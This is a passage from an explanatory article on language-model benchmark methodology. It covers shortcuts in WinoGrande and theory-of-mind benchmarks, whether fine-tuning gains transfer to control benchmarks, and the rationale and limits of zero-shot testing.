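The next step was to look for shortcuts with two partial-input baselines. One removes both nouns from the sentence, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, so a score above chance points to shortcuts.

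| Group score of fine-tuned RoBERTa (guessing: 25%) | Full sentence | Nouns removed | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | 79.41 | 40.35 | 33.88 |
| Original challenge without 37 sentences that people had flagged as solvable by association | 79.09 | 34.41 | 25.00 |
| WinoGrande | 58.45 | 31.05 | 22.34 |

The experts' sentences contained more shortcuts than the paid workers' sentences, probably because WinoGrande's filter had removed many of the workers' shortcuts. Memorization may also have helped the baselines. Both solved the trophy schema, which people often quote to explain the challenge, and Elazar and colleagues found web pages quoting it in an archive of the kind used to train RoBERTa.

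On WinoGrande, though, the baselines' group score was only six points above chance with the nouns removed, and slightly below chance with half the sentence missing. These two kinds of shortcut can't account for a group score of 58%. The claim that the fine-tuned models succeeded because of the training set therefore rests mainly on how the models scored without it.

### The masked-word test

RoBERTa and its relatives BERT and ALBERT learn in pretraining to predict hidden words, so they can be tested on schemas without fine-tuning. The obvious test, hiding the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase", can give the model a hint. A long noun may consist of several tokens, so having two hidden tokens to fill suggests that the answer is the longer noun.

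Elazar and colleagues avoided this by hiding the special word instead. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, which gives "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". The model is right if it assigns "large" a higher probability than "small". In the twin sentence, the second "the trophy" becomes "the suitcase", and the right answer is "small".

| Without fine-tuning | Original challenge, single | Original challenge, group | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, group |
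|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| BERT-large | 61.41 | 23.91 | 55.56 | 12.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.91 | 47.83 | 54.86 | 12.50 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.80 | 57.61 | 58.68 | 20.83 |

The researchers relied on the WinoGrande results because they had found so many shortcuts in the original Winograd Schema Challenge. On WinoGrande, every model's group score was below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers described this as random performance and concluded that models learn much of their skill at these schemas during fine-tuning.

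### What the half-right pairs reveal

RoBERTa-large's scores don't fit random guessing. The share of pairs it got half right was *h* = 2 × (54.86 − 12.50) = 84.72%. The percentages correspond to 144 pairs, of which 18 were fully right, 122 half right and 4 wholly wrong. (The paper reports 354 usable sentences, or 177 pairs, but its percentages for this test don't fit that count.) Guessing on 144 pairs would get about 72 half right, and very rarely more than 90.

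In this test, a half-right pair is one where the model chose the same special word for both twins. So RoBERTa mostly chose one word whichever noun the sentence named. In the 22 pairs where changing the noun changed its choice, it got both twins right 18 times and both wrong 4 times. ALBERT-xxlarge changed its choice in 35 pairs and got both twins right in 30 of them. A model with no relevant knowledge would have been right in about half of the pairs where its choice changed.

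Some invented probabilities show how a preference for one word can hide knowledge.

| Sentence ending | Probability of "large" | Probability of "small" |
|---|---|---|
| "... because the trophy is too" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "... because the suitcase is too" | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The masked-word test compares the numbers within each row. "Large" has the higher number in both rows, so the model gets one of the two answers right and the pair's group score is zero. A tester could instead compare the numbers within each column. "Large" is more probable after "trophy" than after "suitcase", and "small" is more probable after "suitcase" than after "trophy". Both answers then count as correct and the pair earns a point, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

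Elazar and colleagues could fairly reply that a person with common sense would find "small" a much more likely word for the suitcase, so a slight shift in the right direction isn't enough. RoBERTa's grasp of these sentences was clearly weak. But weak knowledge hidden by a strong word preference still gives fine-tuning more to bring out than no knowledge would.

Another of their experiments suggests how much of the gain could have come from removing this preference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande items in the masked-word format and tested it on 177 pairs. Its single score was 70.06% and its group score 64.97%, so it got exactly one of the two items right in only 10.2% of the pairs, compared with 85% before training. If training had taught the model only to vary its word with the noun, and its single score had stayed at 54.86%, the same 10.2% would have given a group score of 54.86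 − 10.2/2 = 49.8%. About 37 of the 52 points it gained in group score could therefore have come without any improvement in ordinary accuracy. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sets of pairs aren't identical.

Ordinary accuracy did rise by 15 points. Fine-tuning may have taught RoBERTa new facts or patterns, or helped it apply facts it already had, but neither score shows which.

### How fast the models learned

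Elazar and colleagues plotted learning curves by setting aside part of WinoGrande's training split for testing, training each model on increasing amounts of the rest, and averaging three runs.

| Training items | BERT, group score | RoBERTa, group score | ALBERT, group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 32.4 |
| 2,000 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 53.3 |
| 4,000 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 55.7 |
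| 10,000 | 31.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| 16,000 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 64.2 |

They took the curves as a sign that training data is a poor way to acquire common sense, because large amounts of it brought small improvements. BERT's curve supports this, but ALBERT gained 33 points between 100 and 2,000 items and only 11 more by 16,000. Two thousand sentences can't contain many facts about the world, so ALBERT was probably learning to use knowledge it already had, or just to stop giving both twins the same answer. RoBERTa's sudden rise between 4,000 and 10,000 items doesn't look like the gradual collection of facts either.

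Elazar and colleagues noticed ALBERT's jump in score and suggested that some of the knowledge may already be in the model, while the reasoning can be taught. If so, the training split would be doing roughly what they think a split should do, and their premise would still hold. But their claim that these models had gained no commonsense reasoning from pretraining would be harder to defend.

### Other doubts about the zero-shot result

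They checked whether the masked-word format was unfairly hard. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, RoBERTa scored 70.06% in this format and 66.10% in the original one. They inferred that the new format is, if anything, easier, which would make the poor zero-shot scores more alarming. But a format can be easy after training and hard before it, because training removes the word preference that the zero-shot test cannot correct for.

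The test also used only a small part of the benchmark. It could use only twins that differ in one special word, and that word had to be a single token for the model. The 144 pairs make up 288 of the 1,267 development sentences, or 23%, and they may not represent the rest.

The wording of the sentences may be part of the problem. Few people would write about buying "a steel property", and a model trained on ordinary text may predict words poorly in such a sentence even if it has learned that steel is hard. The researchers raised this possibility and left it for others to test.

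The results on the original challenge are also hard to dismiss. Without fine-tuning, ALBERT-xxlarge had a group score of 57.61%, and 54.79% after the sentences that people had flagged were removed. On that same subset, even the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 34.41% when the nouns were removed. Word associations can hardly explain all of ALBERT's score, so the remaining objection is that it memorized the sentences. That's plausible because they have been on the web since about 2010, but nobody has shown that memorization accounts for the whole difference.

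### GPT-3 without the training split

A much larger model had already done well without fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa-large. On WinoGrande it scored 70.2% zero-shot, 73.2% with one solved example in the prompt and 77.7% with several. The last score is close to the 79.1% that RoBERTa reached after training on 41,000 items.

OpenAI's researchers filled the gap in each sentence with one noun and then the other, and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. This is the same as comparing within columns in the invented example, so a general preference for "large" over "small" cancels out. Part of GPT-3's advantage over RoBERTa in the masked-word test could therefore come from the scoring method.

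Model size also affected scores. In later tests with this method, models from the open Pythia family scored 54% at one billion parameters and 63% at 12 billion. RoBERTa-large is smaller than any of the Pythia models in that comparison, so a fairer method probably wouldn't have raised its score close to 70%.

The GPT-3 paper doesn't report a group score, but we can calculate a minimum. If every item had a twin, a single score of 70.2% would require at least 2 × 70.2 − 100 = 40.4% of the pairs to be fully right. Many items have no twin, and RoBERTa scored about seven points lower on those that do. If GPT-3 also scored that much lower on paired items, the minimum would be about 27%, slightly above chance.

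The finding about BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT doesn't extend to language models in general. Kocijan and colleagues similarly note that the 2021 analysis focused on supervised systems and doesn't cover the later successes of models trained without supervision. Elazar and colleagues considered GPT-3 consistent with their premise, since it needed at most a few dozen examples to learn the format.

GPT-3's 88.3% zero-shot score on the original challenge is less informative, because 132 of the schemas were in its training data. Excluding schemas that might have been in that data lowered the score by only 2.6%, so memorization may not have mattered much. The test format can certainly affect scores. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, with written prompts and recorded only about 66% on the same challenge, though it seems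 unlikely that the newer model had less common sense.

### WinoGrande in 2025 and 2026

WinoGrande is of little further use for measuring the strongest models, whose scores are close to the human score of 94%. The fine-tuned system UNICORN reached 91.2% in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% few-shot in 2023. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 91.4% for Jev on the 1,267 development items, with an interval from 89.9% to 93.0%.

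Flawed items account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025), specialists translating the test items into Estonian found that 89 of the 1,767 originals, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Kocijan and colleagues quote an item that contains its own answer, in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

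Researchers still use the benchmark to compare small models. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) includes it in a comparison of five designs of about 1.7 billion parameters, which scored between 54.7% and 58.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of the differences could be noise.

In *WINOWHAT*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on WinoGrande's wording. They paraphrased the sentences in its development set so that the blank came at the end, and dropped 82 that broke the rules for Winograd schemas. All the models they tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, Google's Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68%, and OPT 66B, an older Meta model, from 69% to 58%.

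Gevers and colleagues first suspected memorization, but found little sign of it. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%, even though its public training data contained none of the development sentences in full. The training data for the first Llama models contained 22 of the sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those. The researchers concluded that WinoGrande scores overstate how well language models reason, and that the models may be relying on patterns in the dataset.

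However, the paraphrases changed the scoring as well as the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the blank. The paraphrases end with the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two nouns instead. A model that generally assigns "trophy" a higher probability than "suitcase" may now choose it for both twin sentences, much as RoBERTa kept choosing the same special word in 2021. Gevers and colleagues consider the new method a better measure of what a model understands and suggest that it could explain the drop. Under either explanation, some of the drop may come from the change in scoring rather than from sensitivity to wording.

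The Estonian translation replaced every word of the test, and Ojastu and colleagues found only slightly lower scores on it than on the English original. They also corrected the faulty items, which may have helped the models, and tested a different set of models. Still, their result makes it less likely that good scores on WinoGrande depend mainly on its exact English phrasing. Group scores for the paraphrases would help settle this, since a large rise in half-right pairs would suggest that the new scoring method lowered the scores more than the new wording did.

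## Does the gain from training on a benchmark carry over to other tests of the same ability?

The paraphrased and translated versions of WinoGrande changed the wording of a single benchmark. Researchers can also measure what fine-tuning has added by using a control benchmark, which tests the same ability but was written by other people and kept out of the model's training. In a full experiment, they split the first benchmark in half, train the model on one half, and compare three scores before and after training.

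| Trained half | Unseen half | Control benchmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The model memorized items |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | It learned something specific to the benchmark |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | It learned something both tests need, perhaps the target ability |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | It learned a habit that misleads it elsewhere, or lost some ability |

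These explanations aren't certain. A control score can rise because the two tests share an answer format or a shortcut. It can stay flat because the control is too hard for the model or has too few questions. A score near 50% on 300 questions has a margin of error of almost six points, so a real gain of three points could easily go unnoticed.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone with a theory of mind expects Sally to look in the basket.

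Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, HiToM uses template stories about objects that characters move around, and ExploreToM uses stories chosen to be hard for language models. The researchers trained seven models, one for each benchmark and each combination of benchmarks, with 900 questions per benchmark. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for putting it in the required form.

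The model trained on FANToM alone went from 27.0% to 91.5% on unseen FANToM questions. On OpenToM, a set of stories that none of the seven models had trained on, it scored 59.9%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. The other six scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. OpenToM had about 600 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about four points. The results are therefore consistent with a small improvement, but not with one close to the 64 points gained on FANToM.

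In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on OpenToM itself. Its score on a selection of OpenToM questions rose from 46% to 89%, so the benchmark was not too hard for the model to improve on.

The FANToM gain didn't carry over even to a different kind of question about the same conversations. When Sarangi and Salam asked the models to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, the FANToM-trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

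The FANToM questions used in training had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, but the model scored only 27% before training. Unless many of its answers were in the wrong form, it must have been choosing the wrong one systematically, perhaps by answering as if every character knew what the reader knew. Reversing one such habit would raise the score a lot without teaching the model much about minds.

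### Why harder questions became easier

HiToM sorts its questions by how many beliefs they nest. "Where does Anne think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is second-order. The benchmark goes up to fourth order. Sarangi and Salam trained further models on particular orders, with these results:

| Orders used in training | First-order score | Second-order score | Third-order score | Fourth-order score |
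|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model did best on the simplest questions, as a person would. After training on the first three orders of question, it did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, and worst on first-order ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved its first-order score. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models were exploiting patterns in HiToM's templates.

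Zhong and colleagues found a pattern that would produce this result. On HiToM questions, a model can ignore every nested belief except the outermost one and answer with the object's location when the character who holds that belief left the scene. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. Their own HiToM-trained model also had an inverted curve, scoring more than 95% on the two higher orders and 89.5% on the two lower ones.

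The rule explains the direction of the curve better than its exact shape. To average 95%, the rule must give the right answer on roughly 90% of the lower-order questions, but the model in the table got only 73% and 78% of them right. The model may have learned a rougher version of the rule, or a related one.

All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. The HiToM percentages are based on only about 120 questions per order, but the 21-point gap between first and fourth order is too large to be chance.

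### Theory-of-mind training that did carry over

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used the same base model and two of the same benchmarks, but their gains carried over to a test they had not trained on. They trained on 2,000 HiToM-style questions and 1,200 from ExploreToM, then tested on ToMi, another set of stories about people moving objects. The 7-billion-parameter model's ToMi score rose from 55% to 74% with reinforcement learning and to 81% with supervised fine-tuning.

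ToMi is much more similar to HiToM than OpenToM is. ToMi and HiToM stories are both script-generated, with short sentences about who entered a room, who left and where an object went. Zhong and colleagues checked eight theory-of-mind benchmarks and report serious shortcuts in four, including ToMi. The ToMi gain could therefore come from a better grasp of who saw what, a shortcut the two benchmarks share, or practice with this style of story.

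Lu and colleagues looked for the answer in the models' written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's HiToM score rose from 41% to 79%, but its answers were 88% shorter and no longer contained anything like a chain of beliefs. The reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter version that accepts longer texts was more useful. When the researchers gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, that model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 92%, and it still reached 77% when they removed the reasoning's concluding sentence. The reasoning evidently contained helpful steps, but steps that apply a shortcut could also help GPT-4o-mini.

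Zhong and colleagues report the clearest positive result. After their checks found no serious shortcuts in OpenToM, they trained a model on it using reinforcement learning, with the model writing out its reasoning before answering. Its score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a conversational benchmark, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and barely changed the ExploreToM score.

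Training the same model on ExploreToM, which does contain shortcuts, had the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both brought it to about 95% on ExploreToM, but its HiToM score fell from 44% to between 34% and 35%. Training on OpenToM did help on other tests, but only by 3 and 9 points, compared with 43 points on OpenToM itself.

### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. In each of their experiments with Olmo 3, they fine-tuned the model on half of a benchmark and included a control. "Equivalents" in the table are new versions of the training half's items that need the same solution.

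| Benchmark and training items | Score before | Trained half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, regenerated equivalents | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, heavily altered equivalents | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
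| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Fine-tuning on MuSR did not change Olmo 3's score on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective. This is weak evidence that the gain failed to carry over, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on those puzzles. Guessing gives about 24%, so a score of 28.3% means that it properly solved about 6% of them. Doubling that share would have raised the score by only about four points, and each TrueDetective score has a standard error of more than three points, so a substantial improvement in reasoning could have gone undetected.

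The gain is also hard to attribute to MuSR alone, because the training data paired MuSR-style problems with a stronger model's worked solutions. The researchers added these solutions, from Claude Opus 4.5, because the experiments used Olmo 3's Instruct version, which does not reason at length before answering. Solutions from a better teacher model raised the scores further, so the solutions contributed to the gain. Training on unrelated problems with solutions from the same teacher would help show how much of the gain depended on MuSR itself.

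In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 10,000 examples, only 5% of which were equivalents of MuSR items. The models then scored about 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than copies trained without the equivalents. Part of Olmo 3's advantage was due to its comparison copy getting worse during training. One of the Qwen models also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

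ZebraLogic provides weaker evidence. Training on exact copies of half the test items raised the score on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark's test items before the experiment. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so even a real improvement at logic puzzles might not affect it. Training on equivalent puzzles with shuffled clues, substituted categories and new wording lowered the model's ZebraLogic score. The researchers tentatively suggest that so many changes made the training examples too different from the test.

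### The MBPP exception

HumanEval, another benchmark of short programming tasks, was the control for MBPP. Training on exact copies of MBPP items mostly improved scores on those same items, and the HumanEval score fell by six points. Training on equivalent items improved scores less than exact copies did on the trained half of MBPP but more on the unseen half, and it raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

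The control gained more than the benchmark itself, so this isn't shallow generalization. The two HumanEval scores differ by about two standard errors if treated as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The simplest explanation is that writing new solutions to similar problems taught Olmo 3 something about programming in Python, or about presenting a program in the form both benchmarks accept, while repeating the exact problems encouraged it to memorize.

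The MBPP results also show why a benchmark's own score is a poor guide to transfer. A developer who looked only at scores on the trained half would have chosen the exact copies, which did not improve HumanEval scores. Scores on the unseen half were higher with the equivalents, but they gave little indication of an 11.7-point gain on another test.

### How distance affects transfer

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. They trained each model in one of five simulated environments and tested it in all five. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

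The results behind that small average vary widely. Training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, raised its score on the online shop WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1. Both tasks need good search queries, and the trained agent had stopped pasting its whole instruction into the search box. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent had learned to rely on that list.

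Agents generalized much better within an environment than across environments. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. So an agent can learn to do much harder versions of a task and still fail when the interface changes.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on other mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to competition problems. Results on code and science questions improved only marginally, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer could therefore correctly report a gain on several mathematics benchmarks but be wrong to call it a gain in general reasoning.

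*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9% in the fields used for training and fell by 3.2% in others. Because the 18 models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran controlled experiments. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with tasks that depend on medical, legal or financial knowledge. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise found that training often made agents worse in environments it didn't include.

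"Distance" between tasks is a loose explanation for transfer, because it is easy to call two tasks similar after a gain has carried over. SearchQA and WebShop both have a search box, but so do many tasks that have little else in common. To predict transfer, researchers would need to say beforehand which features of the tasks matter.

### More varied training

Instruction-following benchmarks test variety more clearly, because researchers can count the kinds of instruction. IFEval uses 25 kinds that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on IFBench, even though some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval.

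The researchers then wrote 29 more kinds of instruction for training, none of which appeared in either benchmark, and combined them with IFEval's. Reinforcement learning on this mixture produced an 8-billion-parameter model that scored about 45% on IFBench, compared with 28.9% for the standard version. In other experiments, training on a wider variety of instructions helped with unseen ones. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one whose training covered the test's range. *VerIF* (2025) reported improvements on most of IFEval's kinds of instruction after training on only five kinds, so moderate variety may already help.

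Varying the software around a model during training has a similar effect. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to work through a harness, a program that gives a model its tools and passes on its actions. Training with one harness raised the model's scores with two unfamiliar harnesses by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training with all three raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points. Most of that gain came from practice with those two harnesses, but the model also did better with the first harness than when it had trained with that one alone.

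Training on varied tasks may also improve scores on tasks that look quite different. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks shown as grids of text symbols. The model's score on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and problems that includes algebra, rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. Training on 100 mathematics problems instead raised it to 62.3%, and training on 100 programming problems raised it to 59.0%. Since such different training sets all helped, some of the gain may come from a general habit, such as reaching an answer before the length limit. Changes on MathArena's competition problems and SWE-bench's software tasks were inconclusive.

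Training on more datasets doesn't always help. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on FANToM, HiToM and ExploreToM together, and it still scored 59.4% on OpenToM. Three datasets may be too few, or variety may help little when a model can learn a separate shortcut for each dataset.

### Model size

The theory-of-mind and MuSR experiments used small models, and a larger model might learn more general lessons from the same data. The best evidence for this comes from Surge AI, a company that makes training environments. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. Its score on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

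It also improved on every reported outside benchmark. On τ²-Bench Retail, which also tests customer service, the score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. This gain was about 60% of the gain on the training environment's own tasks, a far higher proportion than in most of the studies of small models.

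Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train on a simpler version of the shop or use a smaller model, so their result doesn't show how much is due to the environment and how much to the model's size. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that well-made environments teach general skills.

Comparisons between models of different sizes give little evidence that size determines whether the gain carries over. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer with 3 billion parameters as with 7 billion. *Planner-R1* (2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on one planning task, and both mostly matched or beat their original versions on outside benchmarks. In the study of mathematics training, the models that got worse at logic puzzles were the larger ones. But none of the models compared is close to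 the size of GLM 4.6, let alone the strongest current models, so the question remains open for models that large.

### What the training rewards

If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that gives the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning, as happened with HiToM and ExploreToM. Using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning therefore won't prevent shortcuts by itself.

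Training on a narrow reward can also make a model worse at things the benchmark doesn't measure. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for following checkable instructions, one model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tended to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward for answers that people would prefer.

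Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bare answers to theory-of-mind questions, the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, dropped almost to zero. Reinforcement learning left those scores about the same. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to answer without working anything out, which makes word problems much harder to solve. The drop may reflect this new habit more than lost mathematical knowledge, and a little further training might reverse it.

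Mehta and colleagues rewarded GLM 4.6 for the share of an expert's criteria that each response met, as judged by another language model. Having to meet several specific criteria probably leaves less room for shortcuts than having to match a single answer. This may be one reason their gains carried over, but they didn't compare this reward with a simpler one.

These studies most strongly support the claims that distance and variety influence transfer and that shortcuts hinder it. The evidence on model size is limited, and the effect of richer rewards is mostly a plausible guess.

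### Is it enough to train on every common task?

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a fundamental objection to their own work, which is that developers may not need models that generalize far beyond their training. Developers could train on every common task, so that almost everything users ask for is in-distribution. On this view, shallow generalization is good enough, and the usefulness of language models suggests the strategy is working.

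They accept this position as valid, but want developers to acknowledge giving up the usual separation between training and test data. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between training examples, even perfectly, amounts to handling new kinds of problem.

There is good evidence that the strategy works as engineering. In *OpenForgeRL*, training on the third harness along with the others gave a gain of 20 points, compared with less than 5 from transfer. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in one environment after another mostly kept what they had learned earlier, so adding tasks need not ruin performance on the old ones. The experiments with new kinds of instruction suggest that broad coverage may also produce some of the generalization it was supposed to replace.

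It is hard to tell which tasks the training data covers. FANToM's conversations were in the training data, but requests to list the characters who knew something were not, and the model that scored 91.5% on the original questions did not improve on the list questions. Similarly, a high in-distribution score on a customer-service benchmark doesn't show that the training covered a particular company's customer requests, tools and rules. If the strategy is to cover each use in training, buyers need a test for each use they care about, and they can rely much less on one benchmark as a sign of general ability.

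## How does zero-shot testing work, and why was it proposed?

A control benchmark can show that a gain was specific to one test, but someone has to find or build the control and keep it out of training. Zero-shot testing is a simpler precaution because the tester only has to keep the benchmark's examples out of training and the prompt.

The argument for zero-shot testing is that a training split can teach a model the benchmark's shortcuts, its answer format and the particular facts its questions reuse. A model that has never trained on the split can't have learned any of this from it. If the model still does better than chance, it must be using something it already had, such as knowledge from pretraining. In the toy benchmark with the cue, a model that scores 74% after fine-tuning by following the cue would score about 50% beforehand, because it wouldn't yet have learned to follow it.

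This argument rules out one source of points. Reading what remains as a measure of the target ability takes several more assumptions.

Zero-shot testing keeps a model from learning a benchmark's shortcuts only if the model hasn't seen the benchmark's examples, or close imitations of them, earlier in its training, which is hard to establish for current models. The shortcuts must also be specific to the benchmark. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) concede in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that a zero-shot test doesn't protect against misleading patterns that are common across the pretraining data. A model can also use general knowledge to answer questions without the skill being tested, as GPT-4o did when it answered many MMMU questions without the images.

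Zero-shot testing also requires that the tester not fit the test to the benchmark. Trying ten prompts and reporting the best one amounts to a little training by hand. Abramson and Emami (2022) argue in *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* that zero-shot tests at least leave fewer such choices to exploit than fine-tuning does. Their own scoring method has no settings to adjust, but it was sensitive to extra spaces around punctuation, so they needed some familiarity with the data to use it properly.

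Finally, the model has to understand what it is being asked to do. Brown, Mann and colleagues call some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard" and give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which leaves even a person unsure what to include. A model can fail such a test despite having the ability being tested, so a zero-shot score near chance is weaker evidence about that ability than a high score.

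### The GPT-3 paper's case against fine-tuned scores

OpenAI's researchers gave three reasons for wanting models that work without fine-tuning. First, collecting thousands of labelled examples for every new task is impractical. Second, people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task. Third, larger models trained on narrower data have more scope to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning trains very large models on very narrow data, so even a score at human level "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task".

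"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, cited other researchers' work as evidence, including Gururangan and colleagues on wording in SNLI that gives away the answers, the HANS experiments, and Yogatama and colleagues on models that learn a dataset instead of a task. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned in these experiments, so the paper doesn't directly compare the model's fine-tuned and zero-shot scores.

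The GPT-3 paper showed that testing without fine-tuning had become practical. Before GPT-3, researchers who didn't fine-tune would mostly have been comparing poor scores. GPT-2, released in 2019, scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On CoQA, which consists of conversations about a text, it had an F1 score of 55, more than 35 points behind the best systems by the time of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA zero-shot.

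Abramson and Emami directly compared models with and without fine-tuning on a very small test. One of them wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, but with the same answer for both twins. In one pair, people should take salt tablets when "they" sweat a lot in one sentence and a little in the other, and "they" means the people in both. A model that had learned from a training split to switch its answer whenever the special word changes would get one of the twins wrong. Four models scored between 55% and 65% without fine-tuning, and between 45% and 55% when fine-tuned on WinoGrande. Each model's two scores differ by one or two items out of twenty, and Abramson and Emami agree with a reviewer that these results mean little by themselves.

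### CLIP studies for ImageNet

OpenAI used zero-shot testing on CLIP, an image model it released in 2021. CLIP learned from pictures on the web and the text that accompanied them, by picking which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged to a given picture. To classify images zero-shot, a tester gives CLIP the names of the categories, and it chooses the name that best fits the picture.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 categories. CLIP used none of those training images but was as accurate on ImageNet as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of them. Models trained on ImageNet are typically much less accurate on other collections of images, such as sketches of the same kinds of object. OpenAI reports in its announcement of the model, *CLIP*, that CLIP closed up to 75% of this gap.

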